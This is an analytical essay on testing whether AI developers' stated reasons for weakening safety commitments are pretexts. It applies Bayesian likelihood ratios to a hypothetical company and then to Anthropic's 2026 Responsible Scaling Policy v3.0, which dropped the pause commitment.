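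Some legal scholars would leave out the starting estimate and report only the likelihood ratio. An observer could write that the evidence roughly doubles the odds of a pretext and let readers apply that to their own starting estimates. But *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) points out that the ratio is also a personal judgement, so readers cannot simply adopt someone else's. The observer should publish the probabilities behind each ratio so that readers can substitute their own. If the timing ratio were 1.5 instead of 3, the 45% would fall to 29%, and if it were 5, it would rise to 58%.

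### How hindsight and dislike distort the ratios

If Larkfield's model later helps someone make a weapon, it will seem obvious that the outside tests were useful, and hard to believe that anyone sincerely thought otherwise. Groß and Bayen (2021) describe this common error in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*. People who know how something turned out judge that outcome to have been more likely than they would have otherwise, and they misremember their own predictions as closer to what happened.

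The best protection against hindsight bias is to write down the probabilities before learning what happened next. An observer who already knows the outcome can still try to judge as if it were unknown, and it seems to help to do this after making any judgment with hindsight. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports an experiment in which participants judged how likely an outcome had been, once with hindsight and once as if they did not know it. Two weeks later, they tried again to ignore what they knew. Those who had used hindsight last put the outcome at 63% on average, compared with 54% for those who had tried to ignore the outcome last.

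Dislike of a company has a similar effect. *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias* reports two studies in which people who felt more threatened by another group rated its motives more negatively but rated their own group's motives no differently. In the games in *Experimentally induced social threat increases paranoid thinking*, players suspected more harmful intent in partners who had higher status or different politics. AI companies are powerful, and many of their critics consider them a threat to humanity, so critics should expect to overestimate the ratios. Employees and investors probably underestimate them. Observers can check themselves by asking what ratio they would give if the company they most trust had done the same thing.

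### Objections to putting numbers on proof

Many lawyers dislike this kind of calculation. In *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), Tribe argued that its usefulness in court had been greatly exaggerated and that it conflicted with other important values. He feared that jurors impressed by formulas would come to see their role as mechanical. The Australian judge D. H. Hodgson wrote in 1995 that decisions usually involve a "global assessment" of many matters that nobody can express as individual numbers.

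Numbers can also influence people who should ignore them. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which judges estimated damages for a serious injury. Those who had first ruled on whether the claim met a $75,000 minimum awarded $882,000 on average, while the others awarded $1,249,000. Readers who see "45%" may remember the figure but forget that it rests on guesses.

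Other critics, led by Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, argue that courts really ask which of several rival stories better explains the evidence. Lazic replies that the two approaches are compatible, because posterior odds can express how much more plausible one story is than another.

Political scientists have a similar problem when they try to explain a single event from documents and interviews. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) gives guidelines for using Bayes' rule in this work. *A Seminal Achievement* (Bennett, 2022) argues that even researchers who prefer to reason informally can benefit from the method, because it makes explicit the judgements they had to make anyway.

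The best reason for an observer to do the calculation is that it can expose mistakes in their reasoning. Someone who feels sure that Larkfield lied may discover that they are certain only because they counted the launch date twice. Hunt and Mostyn (2019) take a similar view of judges' fact-finding, giving Bayesian reasoning a "therapeutic" role but not a defining one. The observer should use the calculation to help reach a verdict, but should publish that verdict in words, with a range of figures and the assumptions behind them.

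### Which mistake is worse

How sure an observer needs to be depends on the cost of being wrong. If the only costs are those of the two possible mistakes, an accusation is justified when

odds of pretext > cost of a false accusation ÷ cost of misplaced trust

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the odds must exceed 1, which means a probability above 50%. If a false accusation is nine times as harmful, the probability must exceed 90%.

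A false accusation harms the people accused and may discourage other companies from revising their policies openly. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky warns against making people "afraid of making mistakes, afraid of admitting mistakes". He writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first RSP if he had thought it would be so hard to loosen. Karnofsky had an interest in gentler criticism because he led the revision he was defending, but something similar seems to have happened with climate promises. Grist reports that a survey by the climate consultancy South Pole found that about 70% of sustainability-minded companies were deliberately hiding their climate goals, partly to avoid public scrutiny. AI developers that have to publish their frameworks would probably make their promises vague instead.

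Misplaced trust is harmful because people act on it. Mowshowitz writes that people made major life decisions believing Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and that the company did nothing to correct them. He quotes Ruben Bloom, who recalls employees telling him in 2022 that this was a reason to worry less. Karnofsky, replying to similar complaints about the RSP in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought there was probably some truth in them but was surprised how few people had given specifics. Trusting too easily also makes it easier for a company to weaken its policy again, because a company whose false explanation was accepted has little reason to give a true one next time.

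A public accusation of lying should therefore need a probability well above 50%, and Larkfield's 45% falls well short. Other decisions need less certainty. Suppose a hospital must choose between relying on Larkfield's remaining promises and paying for its own safety tests, and misplaced trust would cost it five times as much as unnecessary tests. It should pay for the tests if the chance of a pretext is above about 17%. Larkfield's probability is above that threshold for every starting estimate in the table, though only just for the lowest. Asking Larkfield a question takes almost no effort, so an even lower probability would justify it.

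### Reporting the verdict

A short report with the same headings each time lets readers compare companies and see where they disagree.

| Heading | Report on Larkfield |
|---|---|
| The change | Larkfield removed its promise of thirty days of outside testing. Its own staff will do the tests. |
| The company's account | When it made the change, Larkfield said the last three outside tests had found nothing new. |
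| Evidence of pretext | The change came less than two weeks before the tests would have begun. The changelog also left out a related weakening, but this is weak evidence. |
| Evidence of sincerity | Larkfield has given the same reason for months. |
| Verdict | Nobody has shown that the reason was a pretext, but the timing is suspicious. |
| Confidence | Low. The chance of a pretext is about 45%, or between 18% and 66% depending on the starting estimate. |
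| What would alter the verdict | A draft of the change from before the launch was planned would favour sincerity. A message asking for a respectable argument would favour pretext. |

The percentage must refer to the whole accusation. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the redundant tests did not influence Larkfield's decision and, if they did not, a 70% chance that the executives knew this. The chance of a pretext is then 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. Adding the claim that the launch was the real reason would lower it further.

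### Testing changes that strengthen a policy

Companies can also give false reasons for tightening their rules. Suppose Larkfield extends outside testing from thirty days to sixty and says new research convinced it that thirty was too few. Three weeks later, a law requiring sixty days takes effect. If the law was the real reason, Larkfield may go back to thirty days as soon as the law is repealed, and it deserves less credit than its announcement suggests.

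Observers should also apply every step to changes that strengthen a commitment, using the same starting estimates and headings. A company usually has less to hide when it makes these changes, so its behavior then helps show what is normal, which helps observers set more accurate ratios. For example, if Larkfield makes nearly all its changes in the last few weeks before a rule would apply, including those that require time and money, a timing ratio of 3 is too high.

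## A full worked case: Anthropic drops its pause commitment

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the company's commitment to pause when it could not make a model safe enough. Anthropic explained the change at length, and readers can also check that explanation against what the company did over the next nine months.

### What the old policy promised and what replaced it

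The old policy, version 2.2, set safeguard requirements for two capability levels beyond Anthropic's models at the time. Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's description of it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If Anthropic could not build the safeguards, it would have to stop. Anthropic had narrowed the detailed pause wording in 2024 but kept describing the commitment in these general terms.

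The promise had an exception that depended on what rivals did. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version was much broader. If another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards, and would then invest heavily in persuading the US government to act.

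Before version 3.0, Anthropic started from demanding safeguards that it could lower if rivals were careless. It now starts from less demanding ones and raises them if rivals raise theirs too or if it has a clear lead. The safeguards it promises unconditionally are mostly ones it already had, such as the ASL-3 protections it activated in May 2025. Security strong enough to stop government hackers from stealing a model is now a recommendation for the whole industry. That level of security is roughly the fourth of five defined by the research organisation RAND.

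Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both limited to "highly capable" models, which it defines as able to compress two years of AI progress into one. It says it will delay as needed if it has a clear lead. It also says it will delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic has not yet matched them. If just one competitor finds a better safeguard that costs no more, Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to match it, but does not promise to delay.

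In exchange, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally, and a public roadmap of non-binding safety goals. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks other companies' models already pose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

Anthropic also removed a threshold for AI that could do the job of an entry-level researcher. If a model had crossed it, the company would have had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks of misalignment to an acceptable level. Anthropic dropped nuclear and radiological risks from the policy without explanation. By Zhu's count, readers of the official account could identify only about a third of the material changes.

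### What Anthropic said at the time

In its announcement, Anthropic said that three things together had made the old policy unworkable. First, the capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, no single company could easily meet the requirements at the higher levels.

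The policy's introduction adds the claim that has drawn the most attention. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could be less safe. It acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who became Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, gave a shorter version of the same argument in an interview with TIME. He said stopping training would not help anyone, and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. The interview was not part of the official account, but Kaplan's job makes it good evidence of what the people proposing the change thought.

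In a post the same day, Karnofsky said he was speaking for himself and that he had pushed for the change for about a year. He thought the revision was "first and foremost" about correcting design flaws, and that a recent realisation that regulation was unlikely had not prompted it. The old policy had pushed staff towards defences against government hackers that they could not realistically build in time. Company leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

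Karnofsky's account differs from the official one in emphasis. The policy attributes the change to "a collective action problem", while Karnofsky wrote that he does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. But he also thought slowing down might be right if the rest of the industry could be relied on to do the same, which he found implausible. Both accounts rest on the belief that a lone pause would achieve little, so an observer should not treat them as shifting explanations.

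In October 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a list of criticisms from Nathan Calvin of Encode. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's defence of version 3.0 as a need for flexibility. This adds to the February reasons, since Anthropic could want flexibility even if every rival were careful. But Karnofsky had already warned in February that rigid commitments could bind a company to the wrong action, so Amodei didn't invent the reason to answer Calvin.

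### Whether the reasons could support the change

Anthropic answers Justice Breyer's question, "Why did you change?", well. It explained that in 2023 it had already expected the highest safeguards to be too difficult for one company. It had hoped that by the time models needed them, clear test results would have persuaded governments to help. It then described how neither the test results nor the governments' response had met its hopes. Few developers have named their mistaken beliefs so clearly when loosening a rule.

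The evidence for impossibility is weaker. Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls the fifth level of security "currently not possible", but the nearest security requirement that Anthropic gave up corresponds to the fourth level. The announcement offers no comparable evidence about that level. The argument that Anthropic could not reach it in time is in Karnofsky's personal post instead.

The exception for rivals creates a larger difficulty. Since 2024, the old policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. That is very close to the situation Anthropic now feared, so an observer could fairly ask why the exception was not enough. Yet Anthropic described the old policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This description was inaccurate and made the change look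 more necessary than it was.

Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and pause, but it believed it would then lose the ability to do useful safety research. It could keep the commitment and use the exception, but it would then have an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and add other measures. Williams and Freund prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep.

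That is a good argument for changing the policy, but Anthropic had more than these three options. It could have promised delays of limited length, for instance, or rewritten the exception so that using it required an independent judgement of the added risk. Williams and Freund themselves wanted more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's safety goals. The announcement also did not address people who had joined or trusted the company because of the pause commitment. Karnofsky at least acknowledged that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the promise was binding.

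The inaccurate description of the old policy is enough to justify an inquiry, because the stated reasons do not explain the inaccuracy. The error may just be careless drafting. Anthropic usually presented the promise without the exception, so its own staff may also have come to think of the promise as having no exception.

### The Pentagon dispute

Version 3.0 came out in one of the most eventful weeks in Anthropic's history, which naturally made people suspect a connection.

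| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Karnofsky joins Anthropic full-time and, by his account, starts pushing for the change |
| January 2026 | The Pentagon tells its AI contractors to accept "any lawful use" of their models |
| 10 February | Anthropic says it is getting harder to rule out that its models have crossed the entry-level researcher threshold |
| Some time in February | Anthropic first has its much more capable Mythos-class models |
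| 24 February | Anthropic publishes version 3.0. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gives Amodei until the 27th to accept its terms |
| 26 February | Amodei refuses |
| 27 February | Hegseth announces that the Pentagon will label Anthropic a supply chain risk |

The ultimatum cannot have caused the revision. On the day Hegseth issued it, Anthropic published a complete new policy, a roadmap and a first risk report, which must have taken longer than a day to write. The roadmap's description of Anthropic's current protections is dated 22 February. The wider dispute began before the ultimatum, but if Karnofsky's account is right, he had already been pushing for the change for many months when the Pentagon made its demand in January.

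It is also hard to see what Anthropic would have gained from the Pentagon by dropping the pause commitment. The Pentagon objected to limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the commitment had nothing to do with either. If Anthropic had been trying to please the Pentagon, refusing its actual demand two days later would have been very strange.

Kaplan discussed the change with TIME, which counts against the more modest theory that Anthropic chose that week to bury the news. The Pentagon dispute should therefore barely affect the verdict. At most, it is an example of the hostile political climate that Anthropic cited.

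### The thresholds that were getting closer

On 10 February Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, its latest model, had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold, but acknowledged that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it removed the threshold, and the announcement does not mention this.

Crossing that threshold would not necessarily have forced a pause, because Anthropic already had the required security. Anthropic would also have had to publish a case that misalignment risks were under control, but it was already writing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. The rule that was about to apply was therefore fairly easy to follow, which weakens the suspicion that Anthropic changed its policy to avoid it.

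The Mythos models may matter more. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei said Anthropic first had them in February. If the company tested an early version and then decided that the old thresholds would soon constrain it, the new model helps explain why a year-old proposal succeeded that month. The model doesn't help explain the timing if the board approved version 3.0 before anyone had seen the test results. The dates of the board's approval and the first test results are not public.

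Anthropic was partly open about the approaching thresholds. It wrote that it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". But it didn't mention that leaders thought the thresholds might be less than two years away, or that meeting them might mean stopping for years. Both facts are in Karnofsky's post.

### Commercial pressure

A pause of that length would have been disastrous for the business. Calvin's list, which covers the year to October 2026, includes deals for $500 billion of computing power. A company with obligations on that scale needs revenue from new models. Amodei called such deals ordinary business, and they probably are, but a long pause would have prevented Anthropic from doing ordinary business.

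Commercial costs also played some part in the reasoning. Karnofsky wrote that a safety policy should aim for the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain", because staff resent and evade burdensome rules that achieve little. He presented this as a way to sustain safety work, and said he does not value business goals for their own sake. Anthropic came closest to making this point in one sentence of the announcement, where it noted that the existing safeguards had been affordable and that later ones might not be.

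The commercial motive is hard to separate from the official one because both lead to the same decision. Amodei has long argued that Anthropic can raise the industry's standards much more effectively from the front. An Anthropic executive who believes this will sincerely think that falling behind is bad for safety, and will also become rich if the company stays ahead. Karnofsky also has a personal interest because he is married to Anthropic's president.

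One check for motivated reasoning is whether Anthropic treats uncertain evidence the same way when acting on it would mean delay. In May 2025 it could no longer show that its models were too weak to help with biological weapons, so it activated stronger safeguards without waiting for proof of danger. In February 2026 it cited the same kind of uncertainty as a reason to loosen the policy. Caution was manageable in the first case but might have meant stopping in the second. Anthropic can reasonably reply that ambiguous results justify its own precautions but won't persuade governments or rivals to join in. The pattern is mild evidence that Anthropic found the argument for loosening the policy easier to accept because it was convenient.

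Decisions in which safety and revenue conflict are more informative. According to Constantin, Amodei listed nine of them, including holding the Mythos models back from general release until June, when stronger safeguards against hacking were ready. He estimated that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead as a result. He also said that rivals use Anthropic's strict biological filters as a selling point against it. Amodei chose the examples himself, and Mowshowitz thinks that in several cases the company had to act as it did for other legitimate reasons. Even so, a company that cared only about revenue would probably not have kept filters that annoy its customers.

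The best evidence that Anthropic meant its February argument is that the argument predates the commitment's removal by more than two years. People who invent a reason to cover a decision do not usually publish it years in advance. When METR introduced the idea of this kind of safety policy in 2023, with Karnofsky's help, it suggested letting careful developers continue if incautious ones were rushing ahead. It added that a developer should then openly admit that its work was no longer safe. The exception in Anthropic's own policy used similar reasoning.

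### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

If Anthropic meant what it said, we would expect it to have kept its new promises and explained later changes honestly. It revised the policy four times between April and July. The changelog entry for version 3.0 was two sentences and a link, but the entries for later versions are much better. For version 3.4, on 8 July, Anthropic listed five changes and gave reasons for most of them.

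Two of these weaken the policy. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular security clearance, and said that having so many readers would help prevent excessive redaction in the public version. Version 3.4 requires only that at least 200 employees see them. Anthropic's explanation, that the company was growing and some of the material was very sensitive, is plausible.

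The other concerns the threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. Anthropic clarified that a model would not cross it if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Version 3.0 used the same measure to define "highly capable" models, the only ones for which Anthropic promises to delay. A higher threshold therefore probably makes the remaining promises to delay harder to trigger.

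Other revisions point the other way. Version 3.2 gave the Trust new powers over outside reviews. By version 3.4 the policy also said that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where it had not promised to pause. That is a statement of intent, so it does not restore the pause commitment that version 3.0 removed.

### The roadmap

The roadmap was meant to replace some of the pressure that the old commitments had put on the company. The version updated on 19 October (Anthropic, 2026) reports a mixed record, but does so fairly candidly. More than two months ahead of schedule, Anthropic finished a system that automatically attacks the company's own safeguards. The system beat the best attacks that outsiders had found for rewards in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other.

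Anthropic had postponed the first phase of an ambitious security project from May to September so that it could concentrate on basic improvements first. In October it retired a goal about keeping its models in line with their published principles, and admitted that it had not tested its alignment arguments as extensively as it intended. In its roadmap, Anthropic says it will try not to make goals less ambitious just because it can't achieve them. Retiring the alignment goal comes close to doing that, although Anthropic said it was reconsidering which alignment goals are most useful.

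### Did Anthropic push for regulation?

Anthropic argued that no company can safely pause alone. Williams and Freund pointed out that a company that believes this can be expected to push hard for rules that bind everyone. In March they judged that Anthropic was pushing less hard for such rules than its argument implies it should.

Its advocacy has since become stronger. In June, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development, though it was vague about what it would do (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In September, Amodei called for slowing the race, and the company granted outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). In its October roadmap, the company promises a policy proposal on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, or an explanation of why there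 isn't one.

A leaked draft bill complicates this. News emerged in October that Anthropic had shared the draft with congressional offices. According to Calvin, it would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the government to block dangerous systems. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted and that the company's ideas on pacing were too new to include. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought it a very bad sign that the company would offer such a text as a starting point as late as September.

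Amodei's next proposal, on 30 November, was considerably tougher. In it, he called for limits on using new models to build their successors and opposed broad limits on state laws, a position Mowshowitz (2026) notes approvingly in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic's lobbying now fits its February argument better than it did in March. But some of the improvement came after heavy criticism, so that part is weaker evidence of what the company believed in February.

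### The delay announced in November

On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the organisers cited the February revision and accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The statement shows how much trust the company had lost, but the signatories had no special knowledge of why the board voted as it did.

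Twelve days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he said that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

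Anthropic's unilateral six-week delay can be reconciled with its position in February, when it argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. It had rejected an open-ended obligation to stop, and a six-week delay uses up only part of a lead. Karnofsky had written that a unilateral pause might someday be the best option, and that he objected to being committed to one in advance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", while arguing that companies need to slow down.

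The delay shows that the February argument supports dropping an unlimited pause but does not explain why Anthropic did not promise even a short delay that would apply whatever its rivals did. If Anthropic can take six weeks for security, it could have promised delays of about that length without losing the race to careless rivals.

CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. On this view, the February revision cleared the way for racing, and the November delay is an early example of the pause. But this is close to what Anthropic says about itself, since Amodei openly argues that being at the front gives the company more influence. The argument is therefore more a criticism of the strategy than evidence that Anthropic hid it.

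### Was the delay sincere?

The delay strengthened Anthropic's safety measures, but the company's stated reasons for it need the same scrutiny. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The company had listed on the Nasdaq earlier in November, so it was not trying to help a planned share sale, but it did have new shareholders to reassure and critics to answer.

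The share price is poor evidence of motive. Share prices often fall when a company delays a product, so Anthropic could not have counted on a rise. Unconfirmed rumours also circulated that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which may have moved the price. Amodei had also been calling for a slower pace since September, well before the statement.

A better question is how much difference the delay made. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. If the company keeps doing this, Lifland expects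 it to matter more, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days so inadequate that he was nearly speechless.

These estimates show that the delay did little to slow AI down, but Anthropic's main stated purpose was to gain time for security and alignment. The staff moves are more relevant to that purpose. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already reassigned dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Moves on that scale take many people off other work and are hard to fake, so the stated reason for the delay was probably real. The criticism may well have influenced how prominently Anthropic announced the delay.

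January will be a good test. Anthropic has said it could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress. If it resumes on schedule, it should be able to say what security standard it required and how it met that standard.

### The verdict on version 3.0

We can start with the same range of estimates we used for Larkfield, from 10% to 50%. The probabilities below are judgements, and each row groups related facts.

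| Evidence | Probability if a pretext | Probability if sincere | Likelihood ratio | Chance of pretext afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | | | 30% |
| The argument was public in 2023, and Karnofsky says he pushed for the change for a year | 25% | 85% | 0.29 | 11% |
| The change came as thresholds were getting closer | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 16% |
| Anthropic misdescribed the old policy and left many changes out of its account | 75% | 60% | 1.25 | 19% |
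| It later accepted some delays and pushed harder for regulation | 40% | 60% | 0.67 | 14% |

Starting estimates of 10% and 50% give final estimates of 4% and 27%. The first piece of evidence affects the result most. Someone who gave it no weight would end at 35% instead of 14%, but even 35% is far too low to justify an accusation of lying.

The absence of a redline adds almost no evidence. Anthropic also lists none for version 2.0, another major rewrite, so it was not departing from its usual practice.

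Anthropic's account is much more likely to be incomplete than a pretext. Anthropic certainly left out many of the changes. It probably also left out a reason that mattered, because its leaders faced a possible years-long pause and the person who led the revision openly weighed business costs. A reasonable estimate of the chance that commercial considerations helped cause the decision is 50% to 80%. Readers would not have learned this from the announcement's brief mention of affordability.

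| Heading | Report on Anthropic's version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| The change | Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It kept its existing safeguards and two narrow promises to delay. |
| The company's account | Thresholds were ambiguous, governments were not acting, no company could meet the highest requirements alone, and a lone pause could leave the least careful developers in charge. |
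| Evidence of pretext | Thresholds were getting closer, and a pause would have been commercially disastrous. Anthropic described the old policy as if it had no exception for rivals. |
| Evidence of sincerity | The main argument dates from 2023. Anthropic announced the change prominently, has since accepted some costly delays, and now lobbies for rules that would bind it too. |
| Verdict | The stated reasons were probably among the real ones. The official account was incomplete about the changes and probably about the reasons. |
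| Confidence | Moderate. The chance of a pretext is about 14%, or between 4% and 27% depending on the starting estimate. |
| What would alter the verdict | Drafts from 2025 that already made the official argument would favour sincerity. Messages showing that leaders did not believe it, or asked for a more respectable reason than revenue, would favour pretext. |

Anthropic could narrow the range without revealing secrets by saying when the board approved version 3.0, when the company first tested a Mythos-class model, whether the directors saw an estimate of what a pause would cost, and why the old exception for rivals was not enough. The documents it filed for its share sale are also worth checking, because they may describe the commercial risk of safety delays more bluntly than the February announcement did.
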